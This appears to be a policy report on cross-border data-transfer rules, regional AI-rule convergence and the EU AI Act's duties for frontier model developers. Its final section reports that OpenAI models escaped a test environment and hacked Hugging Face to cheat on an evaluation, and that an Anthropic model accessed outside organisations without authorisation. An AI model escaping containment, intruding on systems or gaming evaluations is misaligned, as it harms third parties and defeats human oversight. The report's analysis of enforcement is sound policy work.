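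Membership of the scheme cuts across the blocs. Covington's *Global CBPR and PRP Certifications Launched* (2025) lists Singapore, the Philippines, the United States and Japan among the full members. Mauritius is an associate, so it can join discussions but cannot offer certificates to its companies. By October 2025 Dubai's international financial centre had become a full member and Nigeria an associate, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum Fall Workshop 2025* (2025). No EU country takes part. The EU does not accept the certificate as a basis for transfers, and its adequacy decision for Japan rules out using the scheme to send Europeans' data from Japan to other countries.

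Consent needs no approval from a regulator, but under the GDPR people must agree explicitly to the particular transfer after learning of its risks, and they can later withdraw their consent. This is practical for a travel agent booking one customer's hotel in Nairobi, but harder for a company with 40,000 old hospital scans, which would have to trace the patients. Removing one person's scan after training an AI model on it may also be difficult.

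### Restrictions and localisation

Localisation rules require companies to keep data, or a copy of it, inside the country. Governments impose them for reasons that include police access and national security, and companies pay for the extra storage. Other governments let data leave but make companies report the transfer or ask for permission.

Vietnam has moved furthest in this direction within ASEAN. Its 2025 data protection law offers only one general route for transfers, according to *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the APAC Region* (Paulger, 2026), a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum. The sender must write a risk assessment and file it with the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of starting the transfer. The ministry can stop transfers that may harm national security, and fines can reach 5% of a company's annual revenue. A separate law requires five days' notice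 before "important" data leaves the country and government approval for "core" data. Exceptions include employee data stored in the cloud.

A certificate or an ASEAN contract does not remove the filing duty. Vietnam's law treats data exports partly as a security matter, and a common contract does little to address that concern.

### The ASEAN clauses and the joint guide with the EU

ASEAN's model contractual clauses come in two sets, one for transfers to a company that will decide for itself how to use the data and another for transfers to a contractor. The EU has four sets. ASEAN lets companies adapt the wording to national law, while the EU requires them to leave its text unchanged. Both limit what the recipient may do with the data and require it to keep the data secure. The EU's clauses also give the people whose data is transferred rights they can enforce against the companies. ASEAN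 makes these rights optional.

In May 2023 the EU and ASEAN published a guide that compares their contract clauses for transferring personal data. The European Commission's *Privacy convergence in action* (2023) says the guide identifies what the clauses have in common, to help companies that operate in both regions. A company that already uses the ASEAN clauses can therefore see which promises it has made and which it still has to add for a European partner, and neither bloc had to change its law to make this possible.

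The guide does not make the two contracts interchangeable, though. A German exporter who signs only the ASEAN version is breaking the GDPR. National regulators in Southeast Asia have gone further than the guide. Paulger reports that Thailand accepts both the ASEAN and the EU clauses for sending data abroad, and that Malaysia's 2025 guideline names both as possible safeguards. A Thai subsidiary of a German company can use the EU clauses for exports from Thailand without drafting a second contract.

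Thailand and Malaysia accept the EU's contractual clauses for transferring personal data, but the EU does not accept ASEAN's. This one-way interoperability saves companies money and gives them a reason to use the stricter EU text everywhere.

Governments in the region have made less use of their own power to approve destinations. In the same survey, Paulger finds that Thailand can issue adequacy decisions but has issued none. For years, Malaysia's law provided for a list of approved countries, but the government never put a country on it. In 2025 it replaced the list with a system in which the exporting company assesses the destination itself. Each assessment is valid for three years.

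Recognition has worked better between the Gulf's financial zones. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Qatar centres now recognise one another's data rules, so a bank can move customer records between its offices there without a special contract. The three zones have similar laws, and their regulators can investigate and issue fines. The arrangement does not extend to the rest of the UAE or to the Gulf's other national laws. Africa has no common transfer tool in general use. Its regulators had regional harmonisation on the agenda when they met in Abidjan in May 2026, according to ODPC's *NADPA AGM Conference in Côte d’Ivoire* (2026).

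### An example: patient scans from Germany

Suppose a Berlin company makes AI software that finds tumours in scans. It wants to share scans with a partner in Singapore that trains its own models, a contractor in Nairobi that labels images, and a hospital in Riyadh that will test the software. The scans carry codes instead of names, but the company keeps the key, so it still has to treat them as personal data.

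Before it sends anything, the company needs a lawful reason to use health data, such as the patients' explicit consent or a research exemption. German health law adds further limits. Hospitals and health insurers, for instance, may generally use cloud services outside Europe only in countries with an adequacy decision. The example here assumes that this rule does not apply.

| Destination | Legal basis for leaving Germany, December 2026 | Local rule if the recipient sends the scans on |
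|---|---|---|
| Singapore | EU clauses and an assessment of Singaporean law | Comparable protection abroad, through a contract, corporate rules or a certificate |
| Kenya | EU clauses and an assessment of Kenyan law, until an adequacy decision applies | Consent and confirmed safeguards for health data |
| Saudi Arabia | EU clauses and an assessment of Saudi law | Saudi transfer rules, under the supervision of SDAIA |

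The company would use the same EU template for all three, but the assessments would differ. For each, it would have to check which authorities can demand the scans and whether a patient in Germany could challenge those demands. If Saudi law left too much risk, the company could keep the scans in Berlin and let the hospital test the software on its own patients. If no safeguard was good enough, the company would have to cancel the transfer.

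The European conditions still apply when the data is passed on. If the Singaporean partner wants to use a laboratory in Malaysia, the laboratory must normally accept the EU clauses or offer equivalent protection. Singapore's own transfer rule also applies. Singapore has accepted a Global CBPR certificate since March 2026, as Paulger notes, but the certificate would satisfy only the Singaporean rule. The contractor in Nairobi has less freedom, because it may pass scans to another company only on the Berlin company's instructions. Kenyan law applies too. ODPC's *Kenya Set to Gain Economically from EU Adequacy Decision* (2024) lists adequacy, safeguards, necessity and consent as Kenya's general grounds for transfer, and the country's data protection act is stricter for health data. In Saudi Arabia, the hospital would answer to the data regulator, SDAIA.

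Some of this work would disappear under common rules:

- An EU adequacy decision for Kenya would remove the clauses and the legal assessment for the transfer to Nairobi. The company would still need a contract telling the contractor what to do with the scans.
- If ASEAN members recognised one another's data laws, as techUK expects under DEFA, the Singaporean partner would no longer need a separate Singaporean safeguard to use the Malaysian laboratory. The EU's conditions would remain.
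- A common GCC rule could do the same for a transfer from Riyadh to a hospital in Bahrain, but it would not help the scans leave Germany.

A regional agreement therefore mostly helps companies that work within one region. A company whose data comes from Europe gains much less unless the EU also accepts the regional rule, and so far the EU has insisted on judging each country separately.

### What the rules cost

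Good measurements are scarce, and most concern the EU. In *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (2023), Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance, and found 6–14% more digital trade among countries with EU adequacy. Part of the benefit came from belonging to a group of recognised countries, so a new member may gain in its trade with Japan as well as with the EU. The estimate is plausible, but it can't fully separate the effect of adequacy from that of other ties, since the EU tends to recognise countries with which it already has close relations.

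*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare EU companies with similar US companies before and after the GDPR took effect. EU companies reduced the data they stored by 26% relative to the American ones, and their computing by 15%. The researchers calculate that this is equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data. Some of the reduction may be what lawmakers wanted, because deleting unneeded records better protects customers. The study covers the whole regulation, so it does not isolate the effect of transfer rules.

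Neither the two studies nor the OECD's forecasts for DEFA measure what a company would save if two blocs aligned their rules. *Data without Borders* (2026), by Kenya's regulator, the ODPC, makes the economic case for easier transfers, but Germany's development ministry and the EU paid for it while the EU was negotiating with Kenya. It is reasonable to conclude that divergent data rules cost companies money, and probably cost small companies more, but these sources don't support a reliable estimate of how much.

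### Can easier transfers weaken protection?

Privacy groups worry that once data flows freely, governments will be reluctant to interrupt it. They point to Israel, which has had EU adequacy status since 2011. Computer Weekly's *European Commission ignores calls to reassess Israel data adequacy* reports that the campaign group EDRi wrote to the Commission twice asking it to reassess that status, and that the second letter, sent in June 2025, had received no reply. A Commission spokesperson said its task was to examine the protection of data passing between commercial entities. This doesn't fully address the concern, because the Court of Justice has twice struck down EU-US data transfer arrangements over what the US government could do with commercial data.

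The record partly supports the critics. The Commission reviews its decisions regularly, but it has never withdrawn one over a decline in protection. Both American arrangements ended because a private citizen, Max Schrems, brought a complaint. The softer tools have a similar problem. A Malaysian exporter that does its own assessment of a destination has an interest in a favourable result, and a CBPR assessor depends on fees from the companies it certifies.

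Stricter limits on transfers do not always protect people better. Data kept in its home country may sit on a badly secured server or be easier for the local police to search. Where lawful transfer is too difficult, some companies will send the data anyway, without a contract that gives anyone rights. Easier transfers seem defensible where a regulator checks them after approval and is prepared to stop them, but most current arrangements have not been shown to meet that standard.

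### From data transfers to AI safety rules

Some of these methods could work for AI. Officials could map one bloc's AI risk assessments to another's, as the EU and ASEAN did with their clauses. They could also copy the practice of attaching duties to whatever a company passes on, so that a business licensing a model must accept the developer's safety conditions. The Gulf zones' experience suggests that recognition is easier between regulators that both have the power to investigate and fine.

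The comparison is much weaker for frontier AI, because a transfer tool governs who gets access to data, while a safety rule governs whether a company may build or release a model. If the German regulator stopped the Berlin company from sending scans to Singapore, the company could train the model in Germany and export the model, provided nobody could extract patient data from it. The regulator would have protected the patients without deciding whether the model was safe.

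Data rules also offer some protection when only one country adopts them. Germany can protect its patients' scans by keeping them from an unsafe recipient, even if no other government does the same. A country that limits the building of a dangerous model gets much less protection if a developer elsewhere can build the same model and publish its weights.

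## How alike the blocs' AI rules are, and how rules spread

The blocs' AI documents share many aims and principles but far fewer duties. Researchers have measured the similarity in several ways, mostly by comparing published texts.

### The Cambridge study of 327 documents

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) gives the full results of the Cambridge study that proposed the idea of functional equivalence. The researchers collected 99 documents from the AU, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from APEC and 71 from the G20, all from 2015 to 2024. A language model did the first round of coding, labelling passages with themes such as "gender equality". The researchers then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes further and mapped the connections between them.

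The study concludes that ASEAN, the AU, APEC and the G20 have the same ten priorities, including education, work, climate policy and international cooperation. Organisations that share these subjects can still favour different rules. On work, for example, one might recommend retraining and another limits on automated dismissal. The subjects themselves also overlap less than the conclusion suggests. By the study's own counts, work is not among the fifteen most frequent themes for ASEAN or the G20, and "AI risks" is among them for the AU and the G20 but not for ASEAN or APEC.

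The evidence for functional equivalence consists of quotations, some of which support it only weakly. On bias, for instance, Turobov and colleagues treat the AU's aim of closing social gaps as equivalent to ASEAN's call for safeguards when a system is deployed. They also say ASEAN mandates those safeguards, although the sentence they quote comes from the voluntary 2024 guide.

The match is even weaker on transparency. ASEAN's guide calls for telling people when AI is involved in a decision. The AU passage offered as its equivalent calls for AI that fits African culture and aspirations. A system could meet that standard without telling a rejected loan applicant that software made the decision.

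The study leaves out the EU's own documents and the GCC's, so it can't show how close any bloc's rules are to the AI Act. It also ends before ministers signed ASEAN's digital agreement and doesn't examine enforcement. Still, it is good evidence that officials in very different organisations worry about many of the same problems, which they could discuss if they want interoperable rules.

### Other measures of similarity

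National AI strategies call for ethical AI much more often than they focus on legislation. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) checked 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the EU, the AU and the Nordic-Baltic countries, for a set list of goals, approaches and principles. Of the national strategies, 71 supported AI research and 68 included ethical use. Fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation, and only 23 included human rights as a goal.

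Faveri and Bhasin also compared members' strategies with their region's. The AU had the closest match, with only two national goals missing from the continental strategy. EU members agreed with the Commission on economic goals and regulation but gave less attention to diversity and inclusion. The AU is still not ahead of the EU in making common law, so similar strategies do not necessarily lead to it.

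The AU's result also has less flattering explanations. Its strategy covers so many subjects that most national goals will fit somewhere, and several members published their own strategies before the AU did. The researchers included only strategies available in English, which probably excluded some from French- and Arabic-speaking countries. They found no regional strategy to include for ASEAN or the GCC.

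*Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (Nizza, 2025) uses word frequencies and related computational methods to compare the wording of the AI Act with that of recent US executive orders, and finds deep differences. Some of these differences would exist even if the policies were identical, because the Act sets duties for companies while an executive order instructs government agencies.

Text comparisons can also make laws look more alike than they are. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026) used eight language models to compare the AI Act with texts on several ethical theories. Duty-based ethics came out closest every time, but the paper cautions that any law full of bans and obligations might score the same way. It recommends first comparing the Act with a large set of other laws. Without that baseline, a high similarity score between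 the EU's and Vietnam's AI laws might reflect only features that most laws share.

### Companies and the Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, which happens when firms apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term in 2012. The first route can lead to the second, since a company that already follows EU rules everywhere may lobby its own government to impose them on local competitors.

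Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes both routes from the direct reach of EU law. A Kenyan company that sells a hiring tool in Germany has to comply with the AI Act there. The Brussels effect begins when the company gives job applicants in Nairobi the same protection, which the Act does not require.

Bradford set five conditions for companies to behave this way.

| Condition | Meaning | Does the EU meet it for AI? |
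|---|---|---|
| Market size | Companies cannot afford to leave | Mostly; it has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers |
| Regulatory capacity | Regulators can enforce the rules | Partly; fines are high, but many national authorities are late |
| Strict rules | EU rules are tougher than others | On many subjects, though its main high-risk duties are delayed |
| Inelastic targets | Companies cannot escape by moving | Mostly; the Act covers foreign providers that sell in the EU |
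| Non-divisibility | A separate EU version would cost too much | For some duties |

The last condition is the most doubtful. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, it holds when supplying the EU separately is so expensive that a company prefers to apply the EU standard everywhere. Training a large model twice would be wasteful, so a developer that has to document or correct its training data for Europe will probably do it once for all markets. But a company can limit other duties to European customers with little more than a software setting. For example, it can tell only those customers that a chatbot is a machine, or have a person review only their rejected loan applications. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early forecast based on the Commission's proposal, sensibly judged how likely the effect was separately for different systems and requirements.

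Some companies have already treated Europe as a separate market. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, some responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. Apple launched its iPhone AI features elsewhere in 2024 but delayed them in the EU until 2025, citing EU competition rules.

#### How many companies follow the AI Act abroad?

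Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of companies citing the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. The Thomson Reuters Foundation gathered the underlying data, which covers 2,973 companies, in the same project that produced its report with UNESCO, *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026).

The 47% is only about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample, because just 13% of the sample had an AI governance framework and 53% of those mentioned the Act. About a third of the 96 were American, and nearly 40% were in information technology.

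Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but any that sell AI systems in the EU do have one, so some may just be listing a law that applies to them. Mentioning the Act is also much easier than changing how a system works. Across the whole sample, only 12.4% of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

EU rules can also reach companies through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) examines how this could happen in four African countries. For example, a bank that uses a European AI vendor, or a technology company that supplies European customers, may have to produce documents that its business partner needs under the Act. The GDPR spread partly through such contracts. The study relies on legal analysis and hypothetical cases, so it identifies a plausible route but does not show how many African companies have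 changed their practices.

There is probably a company-led Brussels effect for AI, but it is narrow. It should be strongest for duties that affect how developers train a model, and among companies that sell a lot in Europe.

### What governments copy, change and leave out

The AI Act has fewer imitators than the GDPR. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Canada and Brazil as the major economies closest to following the Act's model, but Canada's bill died in January 2025 when parliament was prorogued. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024.

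Governments have less to gain from copying the AI Act than from copying the GDPR. A country with a law like the GDPR can hope for an adequacy decision from the EU, but the AI Act offers no equivalent. Even if Kenya adopted the whole Act, a Kenyan developer would still have to prove compliance with the EU's version before selling a high-risk system in the EU.

The EU has had mixed results in persuading Asian countries to adopt binding AI rules. Utomo, in *Comparative Analysis of ASEAN AI Guide and EU AI Act*, recounts how EU officials visited a dozen of them in 2023 to promote such rules. ASEAN released a voluntary guide on 2 February 2024, the same day that EU governments backed the AI Act. Less than two years later, however, one ASEAN member passed a law that borrows heavily from the Act.

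#### Vietnam's AI law

According to MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance*, Vietnam took several elements from the EU, including sorting systems by risk, a ban on manipulative AI, and the principles of transparency, accountability and human-centred AI.

Vietnam then changed much of the EU law's structure. Its law lists prohibitions separately from its risk levels, while the EU treats unacceptable risk as one of the levels. It also distinguishes the developer of a system from the provider that puts it on the market, whereas the EU generally calls both "provider". A startup that builds a model can therefore have lighter duties than the company that sells it. The law also lets the government reduce or waive some obligations, and lets a national fund give local businesses vouchers for computing power and data. The EU subsidises AI through separate programmes.

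Vietnam's AI law leaves out most of the EU's institutional checks. The prime minister decides which systems go on the official high-risk list, and 17 of the law's 35 articles leave details to later government rules. The Ministry of Public Security has a large role in the data that AI systems use. The law has no equivalent of the EU's division of power among the Commission, national regulators and a court that can overrule governments.

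Vietnam and the EU differ less on testing than MediaLaws suggests. It lists Vietnam's lighter testing among the differences because providers there mostly classify their own systems. But the EU lets providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, and Vietnam requires outside certification for some.

So the two laws use similar terms but are much less alike in who decides what those terms mean. MediaLaws expects Vietnam's version to appeal to other ASEAN governments that want a recognisable AI law without giving up executive control. If they copy it, ASEAN members' AI rules could converge while moving away from the EU's.

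#### African data protection laws

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 follows the GDPR closely, with similar principles and grounds for using personal data, and a 72-hour deadline for telling the regulator about a breach. It also gives people a right not to face important decisions based solely on automated processing. That right applies to some AI systems, so Kenya adopted a European rule on AI years before drafting an AI bill.

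Some of the changes are significant. Many organisations have to register with the regulator, a general duty that the EU had dropped. The government can cite the state's strategic interests to order that certain data stay on servers in Kenya. For companies, the maximum fine is 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The GDPR uses the higher of its two limits, so a large foreign company risks a far larger fine in Europe for breaking a nearly identical rule.

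Kenya could not copy the institutions that keep interpretation of the GDPR consistent. The AU has no board that can overrule a national regulator and no court that settles what the common terms mean. Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria may therefore interpret similar wording differently for years.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that opposes EU-style regulation, argues that copying it is costly for countries in the Global South and that they should write flexible rules around their own interests. This is true where a small regulator has to supervise duties written for much richer countries, but copying also saves years of drafting and gives companies rules they already know. Copying EU data protection law has probably also helped Kenya in its adequacy talks with the EU. The think tank's argument is stronger for AI laws, because a government that copies the AI Act takes on similar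 administrative costs without getting any help in adequacy talks.

### Donors, standards and trade agreements

Two governments may have similar rules because the same adviser helped both, rather than because one copied the other. The EU, for example, helped to produce the southern African model law on data protection. The German development agency GIZ and the nonprofit The Future Society helped both Rwanda and Ghana to write national AI strategies. Such help can make up for a shortage of specialists, but the advisers' template may rely on regulators and courts that the country does not have.

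Technical definitions spread even more easily, because few voters or industries object to them. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the one that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2023. Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) also traces the G20's AI principles to the OECD's 2019 recommendation. Governments that adopt the same definition can end up regulating much the same products, even if they never negotiated with one another.

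Technical standards work in a similar way. The international bodies ISO and IEC publish a common vocabulary for AI and a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for managing it within an organisation. Companies in Dubai and Kuala Lumpur can both be certified under this standard. If regulators accepted the certificate as evidence, their rules would become more interoperable. But the certificate mainly covers a company's procedures and does not by itself prove that a product meets the AI Act.

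Trade agreements can turn such cooperation into a commitment. An upgraded agreement between China and ASEAN took effect on 1 December 2026 (Euronews, *Upgraded China–ASEAN free trade agreement takes effect*, 2026). It covers the digital economy and standards, each with its own sub-committee, according to *China-ASEAN FTA 3.0 to take effect* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Muhammad's *China and ASEAN Bet Their Next Trillion on Paperwork* (2026) reports that the agreement contains no direct market-access concessions. Its value therefore depends heavily on what the sub-committees produce, and they have barely begun work.

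The EU signed a trade agreement with Indonesia on 21 November 2026, which is expected to take effect early in 2027, according to The Star's *EU and Indonesia officially sign 'ambitious' trade deal* (2026). The agreement gives the EU another regular channel to ASEAN's largest economy, but trade agreements rarely require a partner to adopt EU-style AI law.

### American pressure

The US government has moved in the opposite direction from the EU. President Trump revoked the previous administration's AI order in January 2025 (Mok, *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). A US action plan that July promoted exports of American AI to allies and criticised international bodies for favouring burdensome rules. Governments that want American chips and data centres may reasonably hesitate to copy a law that Washington dislikes.

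US trade agreements apply more direct pressure. In a July 2025 framework, Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as protecting personal data adequately. Malaysia signed an agreement in October 2025 that would restrict its power to demand source code from American companies. Malaysia would also have to consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement threatened essential US interests. This clause could give the United States some influence over later ASEAN agreements, although it is not an ASEAN member.

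Malaysia's agreement has stalled, however. Five opposition MPs sued over it, and the government applied to strike out the suit, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026). In July 2026 the trade minister promised to consult MPs before deciding on ratification, The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reports.

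Some of the original pressure has also gone. The US Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs in February 2026, and The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) shows that trade grew in the first four months of the year without ratification. But the pressure could return. In late November the US was preparing new duties on individual countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs after excess industrial capacity probe* (2026).

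American policy is also less uniform than the federal position suggests. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes a December 2025 order to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court. Earlier, the Senate had voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on such laws. States had enacted about 150 AI laws by July 2026, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). An ASEAN or Gulf government looking for an American model can therefore choose between federal restraint and a growing number of state laws.

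### Chinese technology and diplomacy

China offers both technology and a diplomatic alternative. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that people in Africa use the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in education and farming, and that governments across the Middle East and North Africa have strengthened technological ties with China. This may weaken the influence the EU has through contracts. For example, a Kenyan school that runs a free Chinese model on its own computers has no European vendor asking it for risk assessments.

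Countries can use Chinese technology without adopting Chinese law. Vietnam and Kenya have both borrowed from EU rules while buying equipment from several countries. China's influence on rules is more visible in its diplomacy. Mok notes that China's 2025 plan for global AI governance would give the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, a leading role in AI standards. Governments have the final say there, whereas companies and independent experts have more influence in many other standards bodies. Mok regards the proposal as part of a long effort to put states in charge of such decisions.

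The major powers are converging on some narrow subjects. EU, Chinese and US state rules all include transparency duties, and they match most closely on labelling AI-generated content, according to the second part of the University of Turku's comparison. Labelling is a likely candidate for wider agreement because a smaller country can adopt a labelling rule without seeming to take sides.

### What delay in Brussels does abroad

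The EU's postponements reduce its influence in two ways. Companies outside Europe have less reason to apply the high-risk rules everywhere before those rules bind anyone in Europe. The companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's 2025 data were still preparing for the original dates. Governments that copy the EU's law are also copying a text that is still changing. A country that based a bill on the 2024 text may now be stricter than the EU on staff training, for example, because the EU has since weakened that duty.

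The EU's delay might still help other countries make better choices. Vietnam will have had time to test its own duties before the postponed European ones apply. If its ministry publishes what it learns about classification, costs and violations, legislators in Malaysia or Kenya could consider some evidence from a middle-income country alongside the EU's text.

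## What regional rules require of frontier AI developers

Of the four blocs, only the EU has binding safety duties that depend on how capable a model is. Most of the rules the blocs have harmonised cover personal data or particular uses of AI, such as hiring software. A company could follow all of those rules and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons. ASEAN has a voluntary network on AI safety, and the AU and the GCC have no equivalent.

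### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and extra ones for systemic-risk models, whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model counts as systemic-risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides it has an equivalent impact. The Commission's *Article 51* explains that the law presumes such capabilities once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) to train the model.

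The developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the rule covers expected crossings because developers reserve computing power well in advance and so can usually tell before training ends. A developer can contest the presumption that its model presents systemic risk, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that this is not the case, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

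The usual estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text a model is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the adjustment. Training a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 3.6 times the threshold.

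| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Presumed to be a systemic-risk model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹² | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No, but only just |
| 7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, well below the threshold.

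### Why training compute is an imperfect measure of risk

Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and using it doesn't require agreement on how to test for dangerous abilities. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models, but developers can now gain a lot of capability in other ways.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes how the small model can inherit much of the large one's performance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that models people can run on their own computers may fall below the EU threshold, even though nobody supervises their use.

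Developers can also let a model do more work when it answers, for example by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best result. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can make repeated attempts. The first model would be ten times above the threshold and the second ten times below it. The figures are illustrative, but the trade-off is real. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes measuring a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used in answering. This would be a better guide to capability but a worse legal trigger, because the compute used in answering depends on how much customers spend and can change after release.

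Developers could also misreport their training compute or leave out training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check for either.

The lawmakers expected some of these problems. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the threshold an initial one, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with tests of capability, and Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. It is not obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Raising it would exclude the ordinary models that cheaper hardware brings above the line, but better training methods are a reason to lower it because they make models below the line more capable.

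The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results and the number of business users. This is a sensible safeguard against efficient but dangerous models, but it only works if someone at the AI Office or on the panel notices the model in time.

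### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives the developer of a systemic-risk model four main duties:

- **Evaluation.** It must test the model, including by trying to make it behave dangerously.
- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use.
- **Incident reporting.** It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
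- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on, for example against theft of the weights.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these harms, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. They are close to the concerns of frontier safety researchers, and no other rule in the four blocs covers them as directly.

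The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary. As with the harmonised standards, developers can follow it to show that they meet the Act's binding duties, or show this another way. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, is specific to systemic-risk models. Under that chapter, a developer decides in advance what levels of risk it will accept, tests the model against them, and reports the results to the AI Office. The procedure is reasonable, but it lets each company propose its own definition of acceptable risk, so regulators have to be able to tell whether that definition is too lenient.

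The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has promised non-signatories more information requests and closer questioning, which gives Meta some reason to reconsider.

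### What the AI Office can do

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three powers, which the AI Office would normally use in order. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before this last step, the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding.

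Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission imposes these fines itself, which should avoid the arguments between national authorities that slowed large GDPR cases.

Staffing is a weakness in the EU's enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) cites an official figure of more than 40 safety staff, most with technical backgrounds. On either count, a few dozen people have to assess reports from companies with far larger technical teams. Pour Demain, a think tank that wants strict enforcement,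 recommends at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

The office has outside help. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 experts, including specialists in model evaluation, cyberattacks and measuring compute. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model before the mandatory powers took effect, so at least some of this testing grew out of voluntary cooperation.

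### Enforcement so far

The first test of the new powers came quickly. Stan recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes questions on how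 developers protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

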